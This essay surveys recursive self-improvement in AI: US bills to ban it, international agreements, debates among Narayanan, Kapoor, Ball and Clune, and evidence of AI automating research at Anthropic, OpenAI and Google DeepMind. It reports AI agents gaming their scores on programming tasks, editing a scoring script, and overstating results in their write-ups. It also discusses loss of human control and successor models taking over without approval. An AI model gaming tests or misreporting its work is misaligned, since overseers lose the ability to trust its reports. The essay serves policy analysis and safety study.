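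The two bills would treat Model 7 differently. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the lab would be breaking the law as soon as Model 7 could greatly accelerate AI research, even if nobody used it for that. Khanna's bill would let the lab sell Model 7 and use it to write code, and the ban would apply only once self-improvement began. But Model 7 might never improve itself in the strict sense, because it trains Model 8, a separate model with its own weights. Unless the final text covers a model that builds a successor, a lab could go through all six steps and argue that no model had improved itself.

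A ban on an activity is also harder to enforce than a ban on a capability. Testers can find out what a model is capable of, but they have to see inside the lab to know what it is doing there, which is presumably why Khanna wants auditors in every lab. Lawmakers have to choose between a rule that catches many harmless models and one that depends on constant inspection. Khanna's choice, to ban the activity, seems better because it leaves useful products legal and targets what the ban's supporters fear.

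His version is a moratorium that turns into a licensing system. Once the agency existed, it could approve recursive self-improvement, and it would need a way to judge whether a lab had made it safe. Safety cases are not yet good enough for that, as Westover argues. The ban would at least put the burden of proof on the lab, so the activity would remain illegal if the lab's evidence was weak. Khanna drew on talks with METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, all non-profits that work on AI risk. His plan has more of the practical detail that critics found lacking in the 2025 statement.

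Casar has since suggested something narrower than his own bill. Early in November he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress. He argued that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until people had better control of the situation. This suggests a temporary ban, but he did not say who would decide that control had improved. Asked how the ban would work, he referred to the broader bill. If the skinny bill simply borrowed that bill's first trait, it would ban the same models for one reason instead of six.

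None of these proposals is law. Cappelletti gave the Sanders–Casar bill long odds in a Republican Congress, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it after that Congress ends in January 2027. Some safety campaigners also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar thinks a bill limited to RSI might win some Republican votes. Such a bill would still need President Trump's signature, and in September Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

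### Stopping at home first, or everywhere at once

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop American companies first and seek agreements with other countries afterwards. The new department would work with the State Department on an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Roll Call also reports that Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits that include a ban on superintelligence.

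There is a case for the United States prohibiting recursive self-improvement before other countries do. Congress can bind American companies without waiting for a treaty, which could take years that the world may not have. The United States would also find it hard to ask China to give up research that American labs were still doing. But other countries could continue the research in the meantime, and they might have less reason to negotiate once their main competitor had stopped.

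The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team has drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Members would halt dangerous advances in AI capability but keep access to current, safe applications. They would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run and track AI chips to check compliance. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

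This design largely avoids Schlangen's objection. A limit on the size of new training runs does not criminalize using an existing model, and counting operations is easier than deciding whether a model has a forbidden trait. But if researchers kept finding more efficient methods, they could eventually build something dangerous within the limit, so the draft restricts research as well. The research restriction is much harder to justify to scientists and much harder to enforce, since the forbidden work might involve only a few people and a modest number of chips.

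Scher and colleagues think that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. A coalition that waited five years might therefore need lower limits and more intrusive checks to get the same protection. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The halt is meant to last until AI development can proceed without the risks that prompted it. Governments would have to agree on when that condition had been met, and some would probably want to resume much earlier than others. A country that was behind when the agreement began might be in no hurry to resume.

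## The case that there is no single decision to make

People can argue over who should decide to start recursive self-improvement only if it has a recognisable start. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes differing interpretations of how researchers now use AI. Some observers see the beginnings of I. J. Good's feedback loop, and others see people using a tool. Gradualists expect AI to take over research in small steps, none of which needs special permission. The AI researcher Jeff Clune expects a much more dramatic change, but he thinks it is coming whatever anyone decides and that careful people should therefore build it.

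### AI as a normal technology

The best-known gradualists are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They argue that a better model changes little until companies build products around it, people adopt them and organisations change how they work. Narayanan used electric factories as an example in a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners first tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, which did not work. They took 40 years to reorganise factories around the assembly line. Even people who already use AI can be slow to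 adopt a better version. O'Reilly reports that Narayanan cites Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying ones, were using reasoning models on a given day.

In a passage quoted in AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that RSI is more likely to come through a gradual increase in automation than in "a singular, discontinuous moment". They point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI.

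Their main evidence comes from programming. Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the product. AI speeds up the coding, which was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, the job would still take two-thirds as long as before, so engineers would be at most 1.5 times as productive.

In September 2026 Narayanan applied this to a chart of automation at Anthropic that had set off speculation about an intelligence explosion. He argued that a lab can delegate tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole research process, and automate the process without making faster progress. People would keep the work that is hard to specify and remain a bottleneck. He also noted that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed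 by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas.

Even a lab's announcement that it had achieved RSI might mean little. In the keynote, Narayanan said that an AI which suggests many small changes to a model, tests them and keeps the ones that work would be doing "glorified hyperparameter search", an automated way of finding better settings that has been in use for years. At the other extreme, RSI would require AI to replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. And however intelligent a lab's AI became, clinical trials would still be necessary, and they often take 10 to 15 years.

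Newer evidence challenges his distinction between automation and faster progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that benchmark scores are a poor measure of research ability. But if METR is right, automation has already sped up progress at one lab, at least as measured by benchmarks.

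### Resilience instead of a trigger

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, so that no single failure leads to catastrophe. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do much more harm than good if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

The journalist Derek Thompson called their essay one of the best and wisest he had seen about AI, then asked what would happen if it was wrong. He accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks that its dangers, some of which surprise even its developers, justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied that such action is costly and gave three signs of it:

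- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification must be. They add that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was possible because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas the core techniques of AI are well known.

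These criteria are reasonable, but they count less against a law on RSI than against the limits on product releases that Thompson had in mind. A law against full RSI would be precautionary, but it would restrict the companies creating the risk, and Congress could pass it in the ordinary way.

Narayanan, the best-known gradualist, comes close to accepting such a law, even though he expects no dramatic moment when "full RSI" begins. He thinks the human bottleneck is essential for keeping control of AI, and that people could lose that control under full RSI. He considers this closed loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

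Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit called STABL that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly to give early warning. They think most tests favour AI because success on them is easy to check, so they plan regular tests on long, messy research problems. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the AI agents wrote.

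### Ball's case for checking the labs

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, published the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement* in his newsletter in February 2026. He agrees that automated research is unlikely to "happen" as one recognisable event and thinks it has, in a sense, already begun. But he is much less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects will be gradual.

Ball imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small gains in efficiency and 200 investigate new approaches. He uses Amodei's figure of 400 per cent for a lab's yearly gain in efficiency. Ten times as many researchers might raise this to 4,000 per cent if there were many more gains to find. If people already find most of them, AI might only double the figure to 800 per cent, or raise it by a fifth to 480 per cent. The 200 staff investigating new approaches could test their ideas much faster,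 but Ball doubts that AI could easily take over the office politics involved in deciding which ideas get computing power.

In Ball's pessimistic scenario for AI progress, noticeably better models arrive every month or two instead of every three or four months. In his optimistic scenario, superintelligence arrives a few months to two years after automated research begins in earnest. He thinks either could happen, but something in between is more likely.

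He nevertheless opposes mandatory safety standards for now, because he doubts that officials could design good ones and thinks bad ones might make the labs less safe. In the second part he proposes independent checks on whether labs keep their own promises. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, but neither law provides a way to verify compliance. Within 24 hours of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The two sides could only argue online, because there was no trusted institution to settle the dispute.

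Ball models his proposal on financial auditing, which he estimates costs public companies less than 0.1 per cent of their revenue on average. Private organisations would verify the labs' claims under federal oversight, and an insurer could refuse to cover a lab that failed. He acknowledges that the cost might keep new companies out, that the industry might capture its verifiers, or that the checks might become a formality. He disclosed that he advised a start-up in AI insurance and held a small stake in it.

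Verification would make the labs' promises more credible, but the labs have promised few limits on automated research. Anthropic has met its own threshold without having to slow down, and a verifier could still confirm that it had followed its policy. Ball's proposal would therefore help outsiders see what a lab had decided without giving them any part in the decision.

### Whether gradual change can pass a point of no return

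The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no sudden jump. Its model has no discontinuities, since even explosive growth is continuous. But it points out that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, as "the face of Mt. Everest is gradual and continuous". Fermi's reactor is a closer comparison, since adding one more ordinary layer of bricks was enough to make the reaction grow instead of dying away.

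Slow adoption offers little protection inside a lab. A hospital may take decades to trust a new system, but AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and start using new ones quickly. A lab could reach full RSI before most hospitals had changed anything. Narayanan is probably right that the effects on the rest of the economy would still take time, but the delay doesn't help if people have lost control of the systems by then.

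Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan discussed this possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Cotra worried that companies would use AI almost entirely for more AI research, so that outsiders would notice little until very capable systems appeared. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believes AI must learn many skills through real use. He also argued that people can make progress more gradual by measuring it properly. Without some observable sign of danger, he said, the argument for burdensome precautions has the same structure as an argument for preparing for aliens to land tomorrow. That is a fair demand for evidence, but the two cases differ because OpenAI has announced a date for its automated researcher.

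Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, does expect a threshold. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He compares this to crossing the Rubicon because he finds it nearly impossible to forecast what would follow.

Gradual change can still pass a point of no return, but the point is harder to recognise, which is a good reason not to wait for a clear warning. Gradual change does not justify having no rule, because the law often draws a line through a gradual process. People mature slowly, for example, but get the vote on a particular birthday. If nobody draws a line for automated research, a long series of small decisions inside the labs will determine how far it goes.

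### Clune's case for building it anyway

Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which is trying to build self-improving AI. The company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Recursive Superintelligence* by GV, one of the lead investors. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune discloses his role in the company, writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers, and gives three reasons for going ahead.

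Clune begins with the benefits of superintelligence, which he thinks outweigh the risks. It could cure all diseases, provide abundance without further damage to the environment and give everyone a nearly free personal education. But he does not estimate the chance of disaster, so readers cannot check his comparison. He also compares building superintelligence with never having it, whereas a speed limit or a temporary ban would only delay it. Delay would lead to more deaths, but Narayanan's point about clinical trials applies here too. If most of the benefits have to wait for institutions outside the lab, a few years of extra caution inside it would do less harm than Clune suggests.

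He also believes it is "inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", so the best he can do is help make it safe. Anthropic, which has far more computing power than most start-ups, says that RSI "is not inevitable". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or three labs consolidating into an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. If only those companies could achieve RSI soon, a government could delay it by regulating them, and its arrival would depend on a few boards choosing to proceed and nobody stopping them.

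Clune could cite his own company as proof that others can enter the race, although raising $650 million does not show that it can match the leading labs. Kapoor and Narayanan give him better support, because they think adversaries, especially governments, can match the most advanced models within months. This makes a permanent ban in one country look fragile. But even if someone will eventually build self-improving AI, people can still influence when that happens and what safeguards exist by then.

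Clune's argument from benefit is also weaker if someone will build the technology anyway, because humanity will get the benefits without him, though perhaps later. The case for him taking part then depends mostly on whether he makes the outcome safer. And if every careful researcher reasons as he does, more of them will join the race and make it harder to stop.

Clune's remaining reason, that the methods behind self-improving AI can also make AI safer, is therefore the most important. He and his colleagues have worked on Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates varied prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and on Automated Capability Discovery, which uses models to look for unexpected abilities. Developers can then try to fix the weaknesses these methods find. This work is useful, but researchers can do it on existing models without building one that improves itself. Finding many faults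 also does not show that none are left, and Clune has warned in papers he co-wrote that open-ended algorithms can surprise their makers. He promises to increase his company's safety work "as needed" but does not say what result would make the company stop.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan has been the most specific about what would change his views. Cotra asked him to imagine AI systems inside the labs reaching the level of team leaders, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. So would a general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation, or skills learned in games and simulations that carried over to messy real tasks. His team had found that the reliability of leading models rose by only five or ten percentage points over about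 two years, while their accuracy rose sharply.

He could also imagine supporting "some version of a pause" if a trial showed that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox, and if freely downloadable models were well behind the best ones. But he would prefer to control access to the materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, because human forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s.

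In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if, within a decade, someone developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying they are more likely to be wrong if a lab achieves RSI. This is a fair test of their theory, but the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to allow RSI. There would be earlier signs that labs were giving AI more authority, but outsiders can see them only if the labs disclose them. Both sides therefore want more transparency and independent audits, and agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

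Ball gives no single test of his view. But he opposes standards only "at this time", largely because he thinks nobody knows how to write good ones, so a well-designed standard would answer much of his objection. Clune does not say what would count as evidence against his view. A ban that held for decades would cast doubt on his claim of inevitability, but he does not discuss one.

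## How close the labs are

AI now writes most of the code at leading labs and runs many of their experiments, while people still choose most of the research questions and decide which results to trust. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. Outside researchers who tested the same abilities found much weaker results on open-ended research. Since October 2026, direct evidence, some of it conflicting, has also emerged on whether automation makes a lab's models improve faster.

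### Code and staff estimates

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures how much code engineers produce, not how good it is.

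The eightfold rise in code is hard to convert into research output. In an analysis METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa considered how coding fits in with a researcher's other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every experiment needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of experiments, and therefore the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, some of the extra code is probably work that people would once have skipped. In Kwa's model, either AI has made coding at least 23 times faster and the extra code is worth fairly little, or coding has sped up much less and the extra code is very valuable. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

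Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which is presumably why nobody had done it.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a separate METR survey, the median participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps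 because they knew how badly people had estimated these gains in the past.

A controlled experiment would be more reliable than a survey, and METR began one in August 2025. But METR no longer trusts the results, because so many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones AI helps most, so the experiment probably understates AI's effect.

### Experiments with a score

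The largest gains are on tasks where software can score the result. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still producing correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean a real training run would go 52 times faster. The comparison between the two models is more informative because both were given the same test.

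A public contest called the nanogpt speedrun leaves less room for easy gains, because people have been improving the entries for a long time. Competitors train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on eight chips. METR found that by April 2026 the contest had credited AI agents with four recent contributions. The agents may have taken some of their ideas from published work in their training data. Ideas from the contest can matter at full scale. The makers of large models such as Kimi K2 have adopted one of them, a training method called Muon.

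Agents designed every experiment in Anthropic's safety project of April 2026, which studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have partly exploited features of the experimental set-up. People had also given them a problem with a numerical score, which many research questions lack.

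### Research judgement

Anthropic tested models' judgement using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had followed an unproductive line before getting back on track. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

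Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score above 50 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model's overall score would depend on how often researchers go wrong. If they went wrong in a quarter of their decisions, a model with these two scores would beat them about 31 per cent of the time (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 20). The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured suggestions like its own.

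In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models a harder problem, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their write-ups also overstated the results, which is a problem for any lab that relies on agents to report their own findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

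Kirgis and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two questions from other researchers' unpublished work, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running in different software, failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team recorded its predictions before the runs, so it could not adjust them to fit the results. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and researchers may judge other people's approaches to their own questions harshly.

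In both the outside tests and Anthropic's, models do very well when someone gives them a problem and a way to score it, and much worse when they have to work out what is worth trying. But the labs have since replaced the models that Epoch AI tested, and they can use far more computing power on a research problem than an outside tester can.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In September 2026 the company Weco AI published an experiment that it described as recursive self-improvement (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). The researchers changed only the harness, the code around a model that controls what it tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. One agent proposed a rewrite of another agent's harness. The rewritten agent attempted a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget, and the system kept the rewrite only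 if its results on hidden data were the best so far.

In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four benchmarks that the system had not used to choose rewrites, including one on weather forecasting.

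Most of the rewrites were changes a good engineer might make. The original agent always refined its best solution so far, while the final one pursued several strategies at once. It also read short summaries instead of a full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. On a separate set of programming tasks, the agent gamed its score in 32 per cent of cases, down from 55, although nobody had selected for that. One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script. Srikanth and colleagues see this as a good sign, because the agent could have exploited the fault. But a lab would want to know whenever an agent edited the test used to judge it.

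The experiment did not show that improvement leads to faster improvement. The underlying models, from Anthropic and Google, stayed the same throughout, and Weco's commercial agent proposed all the rewrites in the main run. To test whether an improved agent was also better at improving others, Srikanth and colleagues had one propose the rewrites and compared it with the commercial agent, in three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach its score in about half as many steps, but three runs were too few to be sure, and more would have been too expensive.

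### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has investigated more directly whether automation makes a lab's models improve faster. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

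The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

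It is less clear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking the estimate of about 80 per cent. Progress has also sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another new training technique could have had a similar effect in late 2025. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed then, but thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

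If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but not on this project, made a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If both had contributed equally to the old pace and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

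Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises the ninefold estimate to about tenfold because researchers have been using up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra finds the two figures surprisingly close, but self-reports are unreliable, and changing her model's assumptions could easily change its estimate.

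Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic disclosed in November, in which case the public found out almost four months late.

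### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining. The higher the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next, the lower its loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the release would help competitors see where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

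The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to it, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, its models' perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between) fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

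The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly because of training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A sudden fall in loss therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall.

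gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that does not depend on AI. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI has to rule it out first.

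Better data could also have contributed. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small-scale experiments that better data made pretraining 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Some of the change might even come from how it was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and it may not have corrected for this. OpenAI also admits that the test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement.

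If OpenAI was catching up after two bad years, the fall in loss should slow once it has used the research and computing power it had accumulated, but if AI is finding better methods, the fall could continue at the new rate or speed up. Figures from other labs would also help show which explanation is right. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it is an incomplete guide to how close a lab is to recursive self-improvement.

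### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

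Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He used the term for AI that helps build its successors, which includes the ordinary coding help described in the October report. Both accounts could be true if AI helped Google DeepMind keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. The lab's position could also have changed in a few weeks, or his account, given while promoting new products, may have been less careful than the report's. The October account is better evidence because it included figures.

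Anthropic's experience may not be typical. Google's engineers also leave much of their coding to AI, yet Google saw no acceleration. That supports Narayanan's argument that a lab can automate a large share of its tasks without making faster progress.

### Which starting points the labs have passed

OpenAI has publicly gone furthest in letting one model train another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague request, independently carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller model. But OpenAI judged in July that no GPT-5.6 model had reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The table compares what the companies and their assessors have disclosed with the six points at which recursive self-improvement could start.

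| Starting point | Passed by early December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use a new model for research | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do this |
| Code enters without human review | Unclear | At Anthropic, AI checks every change, but people were still reviewing code in June |
| Agents choose the experiments | Only in limited projects | Anthropic's safety project and Weco's experiment |
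| AI divides up the lab's compute | No public evidence | None |
| AI starts a full training run | Not for a frontier model, as far as anyone has disclosed | GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna further, but Luna is a smaller model |
| A successor takes over without approval | No public evidence | OpenAI requires a review before staff use a new model |

The labs have clearly passed the first point and have begun to experiment with the third. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Whether the labs have passed the second point is uncertain because of how companies report it. Google's 88 per cent implies that people neither steered nor contributed to about 12 per cent of its code changes, but someone may still have approved them.

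It is harder to be confident about AI dividing up compute or a successor taking over automatically, because a lab could allow either by changing settings and would have no duty to announce it. Letting a successor take over automatically would break OpenAI's stated rules, and probably the 14-day wait Anthropic has promised, but outsiders would have to rely on the companies to report it.

### Forecasts and the events they name

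Forecasts of recursive self-improvement (RSI) are hard to compare because people predict different events. Clark puts the chance of one round of full RSI by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a person would be able to ask the system to "make a better version of yourself" and leave it to work. He was forecasting what a system could do, so a lab could have one and choose not to use it that way.

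OpenAI's targets are less demanding. In October 2025 it set a September 2026 deadline for its automated research intern, and it says it met it. OpenAI defined the intern and judged the result itself, so this is weak evidence that it will meet its March 2028 target. The intern relies on skills that models have already shown, whereas the 2028 system would need the research judgement that the agents in the outside tests lacked. Lorica reports that Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. That could happen with people still in charge, however.

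Other forecasts extend recent trends. Anthropic expects models in 2027 to handle tasks that take a person weeks, because the length of task they can complete has been doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. On that trend, a model would reach the red line that the essay on OpenAI's framework proposed, 330 working hours or about two months, in the autumn of 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd similarly extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as expecting Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

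METR's assessment led several people to expect these events sooner. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought says he now expects full automation of AI research much earlier than he did before. Cotra writes that if one naively extrapolates the acceleration, superintelligence arrives within a year. That is earlier than the AI Futures Project and most other outside researchers had projected. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over AI research during 2027, and Mowshowitz thinks the real acceleration is several months ahead of that scenario.

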